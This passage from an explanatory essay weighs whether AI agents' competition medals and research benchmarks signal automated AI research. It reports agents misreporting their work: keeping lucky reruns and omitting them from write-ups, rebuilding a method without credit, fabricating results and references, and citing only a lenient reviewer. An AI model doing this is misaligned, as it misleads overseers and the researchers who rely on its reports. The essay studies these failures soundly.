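2. An embedding model turned each summary into a list of numbers, and a program used these to find the human notebooks most similar to it.
3. GPT-5 compared the solution with those notebooks and scored its novelty from 0 to 4.

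| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Human notebooks that earned bronze | 0.29 |
| Human notebooks that earned silver | 0.52 |
| Human notebooks that earned gold | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two scaffolds | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |

Only GPT-5's solutions were clearly more novel than the gold-level notebooks. The difference in novelty between Qwen3-32B's solutions and those notebooks was within the noise. But only 21% of GPT-5's runs and 11% of Qwen3-32B's runs in the same scaffold reached a medal. The more novel human notebooks had earned better medals, but changes in the agents' novelty from one attempt to the next were almost unrelated to changes in their scores.

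One of GPT-5's runs on the cassava leaves is typical. It began with a conventional approach and reached the maximum novelty of 4 on its fourth attempt. The agent then kept refining the new approach, with no signal that its accuracy was limited, and accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row. Bhushan and colleagues found 92 attempts that ranked in both the most novel fifth and the lowest-scoring fifth. The agent went on refining after 87% of them, and the median effect on the score was zero.

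The comparison is weaker than it appears. The human medal notebooks were submitted after the competitions had closed, so their writers could read everyone's solutions first and probably didn't stray far from them. The scale also rewards difference regardless of quality. When Bhushan and colleagues scored solutions written for a different competition, these got 2.39, well above GPT-5. The GPT-5 judge agreed fairly well with three human annotators on 300 attempts (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the annotators were judging novelty compared with the agent's own earlier attempts. Nobody checked the comparison with human notebooks in the same way.

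In 2025 the best agent on *MLRC-Bench*, an earlier test made up of seven competitions on current research problems, closed 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry. On this test, too, the solutions that a language model rated as innovative did not reliably perform well.

GPT-5's medal rate is also far below the rates of around 70% or more that newer systems reach on MLE-bench, and the study can't show whether those systems win by being more original or by being better at tuning. It does show that an agent can easily produce unusual methods, but an unusual method that scores badly on one dataset has no advantage to carry over to others.

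### ScientistTwo and its 86 papers

The strongest evidence that agents can now do better than this comes from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had a system of agents try to beat the method in each of 107 papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. The system succeeded in 86 cases. The average gain was 25.2%.

For each paper, the system lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas for fixing them, and ranks the ideas by novelty. It tries the top ideas on a small part of the benchmark and drops the ones that do much worse than the original. Promising ideas go on to the full benchmark, usually several datasets with several metrics, and later rounds revise them in light of the results. The system then picks the best idea, removes its components one at a time to see which ones matter (an ablation study), and writes a paper. AI reviewers criticise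 the paper, and the system runs further experiments to answer them. Each paper takes about two and a half days and costs about $3,800. The system mainly used Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The median gain is 7.7%, but a few very large gains pull the average up to 25.2%, so the average doesn't mean that breakthroughs were common. Both figures leave out the 21 failures, and counting each as zero would lower the average to about 20%.

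Nam and colleagues' comparison of ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that mostly searches the settings of existing code, helps to show how much of the gain comes from tuning. On the same 33 papers from one conference, the median gain was 7.0% for ScientistTwo and 3.7% for AutoSOTA. On four papers from another conference, it was 2.2% for ScientistTwo and 5.0% for AutoSOTA. Nam and colleagues examined AutoSOTA's changes to papers from the second conference and found only edits of a few lines, with no new algorithmic components. Taken at face value, these results mean that tuning alone achieves about half of ScientistTwo's typical gain on the larger set and exceeds it on the smaller one.

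DynaSpec-RAG, one of ScientistTwo's methods, changes how a published forecasting method works. Both methods forecast a series, such as electricity use, by finding similar stretches of history and blending them into the forecast. The published method copies the retrieved curves whole. DynaSpec-RAG starts each curve from the last observed value, splits it into slow trends and fast fluctuations, learns how much weight to give each part, and ignores the retrieved history if it doesn't help on validation data. Its average squared error over seven datasets was 0.1892, compared with 0.1940 for the original, an improvement of 2.5%. It did better on six of the seven and slightly worse on electricity. Nam and colleagues report that it also works on datasets from other fields without retraining.

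So DynaSpec-RAG keeps a small advantage on other data, which meets half of the definition. There is little evidence on the other half for the collection as a whole, because the system tests ideas at the size the original papers used and doesn't routinely check whether a method still does better with a much larger model or much more data.

The system also refines its ideas and picks the best one on the same full benchmark used to report the gain. With ten equally good ideas, the best will look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, as with the best of ten Kaggle submissions. That could explain some of the gains of two or three percent, but hardly the largest ones. The agents also keep engineering their method until it beats the published result, while the published method gets no such extra effort. Nam and colleagues had the code rerun and the reported scores held up, which rules out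 made-up numbers but doesn't correct for the selection.

Many papers by people have the same faults, since researchers also choose their final method by looking at the benchmark and rarely retune a rival method as carefully as their own. Nine experienced reviewers read 33 of ScientistTwo's papers alongside the accepted human ones and rated the two sets equal overall. They slightly preferred the human papers' methods and more clearly preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks. Nam and colleagues say that the system does not yet consistently reach the level of the most highly rated conference papers, and that the next step is to go beyond "local algorithmic refinements". Most published machine-learning research consists of such refinements, so an agent that produces them in three days is doing a real part of a researcher's job, although none of its results yet resembles the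 gap that ImageNet entrants saw in 2012.

### An attempt to rediscover one paper

ScientistTwo succeeds if it beats the last paper by any margin. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents a harder test, InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can find an improvement as large as one that people recently found, without having seen the paper that reported it.

In the first version, which Epoch AI published in October, the human innovation was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training a language model in which the model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished training too early for SDPO to be in their training data. Each got a strong existing baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, about 16 days on eight GPUs, but no internet access. They had to come up with a new technique, implement it, run the experiments and write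 up the results.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after equal training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure was 15%. The method also seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

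Both agents claimed more than they had found. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its own. Both agents explained their new mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. A program that graded only the final score would have recorded some progress, and people had to read the code and logs to find out that most of it was noise.

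A single paper is a narrow test, and Owen and Bye chose SDPO knowing it had succeeded. Most research groups that used 3,000 GPU-hours to look for a new training technique would probably also fail to find one as good, and no human team tried the task under the same conditions. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result is good evidence that these two agents can't reliably produce a strong new method on request, but much weaker evidence of how far behind people they are.

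The follow-up tests are more surprising because the models only had to make a known method work in an unfamiliar codebase, not invent one. That sounds like the kind of engineering that competition medals reward. By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it, but still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too failed to match the published result.

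Fable 5.1 seems to have known the answer, SDPO. It began to implement the method, but after several negative results it switched to one of its own that contributed little. Someone who had read the SDPO paper and trusted it would look for a bug. A researcher who gets a few bad runs with a new idea has no such paper to rely on, and has to work out whether the idea or the experiment is wrong.

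## Choosing the next experiment and reading unclear results

Kaggle competitors rarely have to interpret unclear results, because every attempt gets a comparable score. A team can rank a neural network against a set of decision trees without understanding why either does well. Better predictions count even if they come from a bug or from three extra days of training.

A researcher needs to know what caused a gain, and a single score can't show that.

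### One gain with four explanations

In the sample task published with *TasteVal*, Oliver Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment choice, a researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, full of menus, cookie notices and spam. The researcher picks 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's log loss on clean text, averaged over the nine languages, and lower is better.

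Suppose the researcher writes a filter that removes the junk. Without the filter the loss is 4.10, and with it 4.06 (these numbers, and the ones that follow, are invented). The gain of 0.04 has at least four possible causes:

- The idea is right, and the model learns more from cleaner text.
- The code has a bug. The score counts every language equally, but the pool holds about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. If the filter removes mostly Chinese pages and the script doesn't correct for that, the model sees a larger share of Zulu, and the average loss may fall for that reason alone.
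- The random seed, which sets the model's starting values, was a lucky one.
- The filtered version had more computing. The researcher tried six learning rates (the size of the steps in which a model adjusts itself) with the filtered text and only one with the unfiltered text.

The random seed is the easiest to reason about. If repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028, so a gain of 0.04 is only 1.4 standard errors. With four runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.014. If the gap is still 0.04, it is unlikely to be luck.

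Each explanation calls for a different follow-up. The costs assume two GPU-hours per run.

| Explanation | Follow-up runs | Result if the explanation is right | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Three more runs of each version | The gap shrinks towards zero | 12 |
| Extra computing | Five more learning rates for the unfiltered text | The unfiltered version catches up | 10 |
| Bug in the language mix | Four runs that remove as many pages per language as the filter did, but at random | Random removal helps as much as the filter | 8 |
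| The idea | Four runs of each version on a second collection of web text | The gain appears again | 16 |

The whole list would take 46 GPU-hours, and participants in TasteVal get 40 for an entire project, so the researcher has to choose which experiments to run and in what order. Counting the tokens of each language in the two selections takes minutes, uses no GPU time, and would expose the bug. Repeating the runs should probably come next, because the other comparisons are hard to interpret until the researcher knows how large the noise is.

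A failed experiment is just as ambiguous. If the filtered model had also scored 4.10, the idea could be wrong, but a bug could have switched the filter off, the seed could have been unlucky, or the model could have been too small to benefit. Suppose the filter really improves the loss by 0.04, and the researcher keeps only ideas whose measured gain is at least two standard errors. With one run of each version, the researcher would keep this idea about 28% of the time. With four runs of each, that rises to about 80%.

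### How TasteVal separates experiment choice from coding

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has eight tasks, on subjects including selecting training data, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in models' training data.

The participant, who can be a model or a person, describes experiments in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether the participant is human. Another model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself. After each submission the participant sees a score on validation data, but not the test score that determines the final result. A run ends after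 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each expert was first paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each task under the same limits as the models, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, while a model's result is the average of its six attempts.

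The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

Two runs seldom end on the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score and counts that run as taking the full 40 hours. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0, which the model passed after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with 0.8, which the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Multipliers are combined across tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. Many older models never get close to the experts, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 and convert the result.

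| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |

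Opus 5.5 needed less than half the GPU time of the best expert, and it is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result (2.25). An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

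The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores show no such speed-up and have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023.

Both trends can be true if extra GPU time brings diminishing returns. Suppose that, late in a run, each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score. A model that finishes 0.1 ahead of the expert will have passed the expert's final score in half the time, so a modest lead in quality gives it a multiplier of 2. The multiplier is the better guide for a lab that is short of GPUs, and the final score is the better guide to how good the resulting model or dataset will be. The multiplier covers only experiments done one after another, so a value of 2 means the same result in half the time on the same GPU, not the same result with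 half as many GPUs.

### What the models did with noisy results

Despite their lead, the models handled noise worse than the best experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs used their first experiment to measure the spread between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one early, while people usually changed one thing at a time. In the best human runs, people proposed about 49 experiments per run on average and cancelled about five. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24 and cancelled fewer than one.

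Skipping the repeats probably did the models little harm on these tasks. To estimate the noise, the researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each. The estimated gap between a single run's score and the experiment's true average was only about a fifth of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so one run is usually informative. A single run would be much less informative in a contest like the nanoGPT speedrun, where the gains are small and agents that measured the noise tended to finish near the top.

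Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. For each of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, they gave the models its description and the earlier scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that noise allows.

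More thinking between experiments may help. In one variant, Opus 5.0 could not idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. It often began writing down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run, both good habits for human researchers too. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be noise.

Separating the participant from the Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it only chose experiments. When it did both, it ran about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to act on noise in the validation score.

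### A score is still a score

One objection to TasteVal is that the participant is still optimising a metric. Two months before TasteVal appeared, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argued more generally, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, that improving a number step by step can't teach agents to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise a failed approach. On this view, TasteVal is still a Kaggle-style competition, though it is better designed and better measures how fast competitors improve.

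Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of the objection themselves. They made "messy" versions of four tasks, which gave the participant no validation data and no scores. The instructions mentioned a hidden score but not how to calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt the messy versions and would presumably have been slower on them too, so these figures understate how well the models compare with people who also lack a score.

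Both models built their own test sets in almost every run, which is close to what a competition's host does. Opus 4.5 mostly took them from its own training data, and its results on them often predicted the hidden score badly. Opus 5.0 did this more sensibly, often searching for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data looked like.

Jaffe and Sherburn say their test covers designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not choosing the problem. The tasks are easy to verify, typically taking under ten minutes to score, and they need one GPU, while frontier labs run many experiments in parallel at a much larger scale. On METR's 16-factor messiness scale, they rate their own tasks 7.5 on average, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. They add that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important for frontier research.

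Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 submissions from 18 models. A model with web access sorted the submissions into four classes, from tuned versions of existing recipes to methods with at least one component absent from the literature. It put none of them in the last class, and none of the human submissions either, so 40 GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the tasks may not require new ideas. They warn that the trend could slow if further progress needs new ideas.

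### Agents on the questions of two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tried to test the parts of research that a score leaves out. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main research question of a paper that isn't yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

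Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but this is a noisy test. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

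The first question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The second, from a team that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that detects when such a model is losing accuracy on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

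Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use, GPU time, the open internet, and several AI tools that review papers. The agents had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth after both submitted papers that the agents themselves rated below the acceptance threshold.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered this part expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

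The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring the personality paper 2 and the TabPFN paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both reviewers were impressed by the literature review and noted that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in the finding that training a model on only the style of misbehaviour did not make it misbehave more widely.

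The agents were fairly good at interpreting individual results. The personality agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, so that extra computing could not explain any difference in performance, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. When a second model briefly seemed to reverse the main finding of the TabPFN paper, the TabPFN agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents had more trouble deciding what a series of results meant for the whole project.

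### Five ways the agents failed

The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They tested their ideas on small sets of data, mostly synthetic or hand-picked, and rejected an idea if it failed there. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. By the 72% calculation above, an agent that drops ideas after one weak test will drop many good ones. These agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so they dropped those first.

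The agents responded to criticism without much creativity, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. One outside AI tool was more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

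Neither agent backtracked far enough. Both reran experiments and dropped particular claims, but neither started again with a different approach. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days polishing a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues may have encouraged this by giving it no way to finish without a paper, but it had plenty of time and money left to try something else.

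The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half their model budget, even though they could check how much was left at any time. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues think agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in a given time because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

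The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early and ignores it days later. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent had received a paid review, but only one used it.

These failures look like one large fault in some places and several small ones in others. Some coauthors attribute them to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents settled on an early belief and reasoned badly from it.

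### How far to trust two rejections

Two research questions are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs in all, two of them early trials without extended reasoning. They also chose the questions and interpreted the logs themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, which could influence their research. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them and published the reviews and many of the logs.

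Bias may have lowered the scores somewhat, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote in his notes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The complaint is fair from a collaborator, but a neutral referee would not have had another paper to compare it with. Still, bias is unlikely to have turned two good papers into clear rejections, because the agents' AI reviewer also rejected them, and its main objections overlapped with the human ones.

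The scaffold may be partly to blame. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models crashed the TabPFN session 14 times and the personality session five times, and the agent lost some of its memory of its work with each restart. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argues that budgeting, keeping a research notebook and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

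To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget again, this time by spending too quickly. It used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. One improvement was that it found real data that had changed over time instead of relying on synthetic changes. Kirgis and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the OpenClaw scaffold using logs from the early trials. This had little success, partly because Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example.

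Both tests of the scaffold used general-purpose software, and a scaffold built for research might do better. TrainExplorer's gains on PostTrainBench came from such a scaffold, but the agent there had a score to guide it.

### When a paper and its experiments disagree

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents had misreported their experiments. In five cases, a subagent doing part of the work for the main agent made up or misstated a result, and the main agent caught the problem each time. Other agents have been much less careful.

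*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, a set-up in which three agents each wrote three papers from start to finish on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to a leading conference (5.42). When reviewing agents could also open the code, logs and results, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85.

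Zhang and colleagues then compared each paper with its files by hand.

| Share of 39 papers per agent | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers or settings in the paper don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Some references are invented or wrong | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments are too small for the question | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the agent's own plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

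Some of the mismatches are fabrications, such as results for a rival method that the agent never ran. Others are settings in the text that differ from those in the code. Codex was the most honest agent, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with thirteen for Kimi Code, and often labelled the result a pilot study. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

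When Codex repeated the GPU-based topics on faster GPUs, its average score from the reviewers who could see the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The instructions may explain part of the weakness in the experiments. In their checklist, Zhang and colleagues told the agents to use a fixed random seed, but they then counted the use of a single seed as one sign that an experiment was too small.

These models are from early 2026, and newer agents may fabricate less. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a subtler error in papers by nine research agents, in which a number exists in the agent's files but belongs to a different result from the one the paper describes. A program that checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts almost all of these errors. *Beyond fabrication* also describes a stricter checker that traces each number to its source. Its approvals are reliable, but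 it fails to confirm many numbers that a person can trace.

Papers by people have this problem too. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports that rerunning the released code for MMD-FUSE, a statistical test, showed that the MMD-FUSE paper states a setting the code does not use.

Kaggle doesn't need to check any of this, because a team's write-up doesn't affect its medal. A research paper is mostly write-up, and other researchers will build on its claims.

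### Why the two tests point different ways

TasteVal and the shadow evaluations both included Opus 4.8, so a difference between model generations can't explain their different results. On TasteVal, it matched the best experts' final scores (1.01) and used slightly more GPU time. In the shadow evaluations, it wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected.

Most of the difference probably comes from what TasteVal's organisers do for the participant. Each of the five failures corresponds to something in their rules.

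| Failure in the shadow evaluations | What TasteVal provides |
|---|---|
| Misjudging what counts as good work | A validation score for every submission |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | No help with new ideas, but a quick score for each one |
| Staying with a failing approach | Scores that reveal a stall, and credit for the best earlier submission |
| Leaving the budget unspent | A rule that the participant must use all the GPU time |
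| Forgetting instructions | Other models that check each experiment against the rules |

A Kaggle competition also provides the first and third of these, as long as the team's validation is sound. The messy version of TasteVal removed only the score, and the multiplier still fell by about half.

The two tests also set different standards. TasteVal gave its experts the same 40 hours as the models. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had six days to meet the standard of conference papers that had taken people months, and nobody gave a human researcher the same question, budget and deadline. Many good researchers would fail to write a publishable paper in six days, although they would probably not stop with half the budget unspent.

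Newer models might do better on the open questions. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 is about 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.0 already chose better test data than Opus 4.5 when it had no score to follow, which matters because poor choice of data was one of the reviewers' main complaints about the shadow papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

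## Do medals give early warning of automated AI research?

Someone who knew only that Claude Opus 4.8 was good at Kaggle could not have predicted that it would match experts on TasteVal and then write two papers that experts rejected. Medal rates are still part of the public case that AI systems will soon automate AI research, and Clark lists them among the reasons for a forecast of 60% or more by the end of 2028. The argument from medals to automated research has three premises:

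1. Engineering of the kind that competitions test is most of what AI research needs.
2. A medal shows a general ability, which the agent can also use outside competitions.
3. Medal rates rise before AI systems automate research, and early enough for people to react.

The argument that medals give early warning assumes that most of a lab's work resembles competitions, that skill at competitions carries over to that work, and that the medal rate rises before the work is automated. If either of the first two assumptions is false, agents could win every medal without changing the lab's research much.

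### Lego or general relativity

Clark argues that AI research is more like building with Lego than like discovering general relativity. In Clark's account, researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, such as the training data or the computing, and see what breaks. Then they find an engineering fix and scale up again. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input. The rest of the time, the field advances by what Clark calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. An AI system that never had a radical idea could therefore still improve its successor, though more slowly than one that did.

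Clark cites MLE-bench, CORE-Bench and METR's time horizon as evidence that agents can do this engineering. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to get a published paper's code running and answer questions about the output. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. Much of a researcher's day now falls within that range, since tasks such as cleaning data or launching an experiment take a few hours.

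Clark is more cautious about ideas, writing in the May 2026 essay that AI could not yet invent radically new ones and that the signs to the contrary were small. For example, mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned a much stronger claim in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis said to have been produced via Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Clark had allowed for such a result by noting that mathematics might be unusually suited to AI.

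A bigger problem with using medals as an early warning is that Clark's loop and a Kaggle competition involve different engineering. The hard step in the loop is finding out what broke when a system was scaled up. An agent in MLE-bench has one GPU and one day, and it never works on a scaled-up system.

OpenAI used to run a test that came closer. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 problems from the company's own history, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The agent got the code and the logs and had to explain the cause. In the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the best of the three models compared solved 5.8%. GPT-5.5 meanwhile did better than its predecessor on Kaggle competitions. The 5.8% is probably too low, because a review later found that agents could not have solved some of the problems under the test's conditions, and OpenAI dropped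 the test. The result still suggests that an agent can be good at the engineering in competitions and poor at the engineering that a large training run depends on.

### What eight researchers said about their hours

Whether engineering is most of the work depends partly on how researchers spend their time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities about this. All of them, including those senior enough to plan other people's work, described coding and debugging as important and slow. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest these took comparatively little time. All eight expected AI to speed up research over the next five years mainly through engineering.

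Owen then described two tasks and asked what would follow if an AI system could do them on its own. In one, it had to replace the usual method a supplied language model uses to relate words to one another with one that needs less computation, then train the model further and measure the effect. In the other, it had to fix an error in code that runs on a GPU. Six of the eight thought such a system would automate a substantial part of their hours, about half judging by their descriptions. One said 60%. Another thought the first task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

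Six of the eight researchers also doubted that AI would manage this soon, and they were too pessimistic. In the shadow evaluations two years later, agents repaired machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. If the eight researchers were right about the value of such an agent, labs should by now have given agents about half of their research staff's hours.

Some interviewees also gave reasons why the saving could be smaller. One imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and being told that the method had failed. The researcher would then have to check whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake, which would take up some of the hours saved on coding. Another pointed out that frontier work includes methods that fail on small models and work only at large scale, which nobody can learn from existing examples. Two of the eight thought the example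 tasks were too easy to matter much, because their own work depended on more open-ended problems.

Eight people are a small sample, and nobody timed their work. But the interviews support the premise in one form, since engineering took up most of the hours. That doesn't mean faster engineering would make research much faster.

### The slowest part sets the pace

Kapoor and Narayanan make this reply in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, citing Amdahl's law, which also gives the limit on the speedup when people keep choosing the questions.

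If AI does 40% of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. A project that used to take 100 days would take 64, with 60 of those spent on work that AI doesn't do. Making the AI part a hundred times as fast would save less than four more days.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
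|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 50% row is roughly what Owen's researchers had in mind, and it gives at most a twofold speedup. Only the bottom two rows give large speedups. So Clark disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan mainly about how much of the work AI will leave untouched, and the last few percent greatly affect the speedup. Elsewhere in the essay, Clark uses the same law to predict that slow steps such as drug trials will limit AI's effect on the economy, but he doesn't apply it to AI labs.

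The formula assumes that the untouched work stays the same, but a lab with very cheap engineering could try more ideas instead of choosing them more carefully. If one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works and only one in fifty of an agent's, the agent finds as many good ideas by testing five times as many. This approach is excellent for a program that runs in seconds, and the autoresearch loop works this way. If each idea needs a week on a large cluster, the lab would use five times as much computing for the same result.

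The formula may also be too generous because, even after an agent has written the code, the experiment takes as long as the GPUs need to run it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that some bottlenecks become visible only after others are removed. Few people talked about high-quality practice environments for reinforcement learning, or about the electricity supply for data centres, until progress depended on them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on goals that a program can check, such as making AI systems cheaper to run, but they doubt that such gains will add up to explosive progress in general.

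A lab could settle part of this by measuring how much of the work AI has not affected. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track automation, including software that records how researchers spend their time. If engineering has shrunk from half of a researcher's week to a tenth while projects take nearly as long as before, Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the present, regardless of the medal rate.

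### What a medal shows about a person

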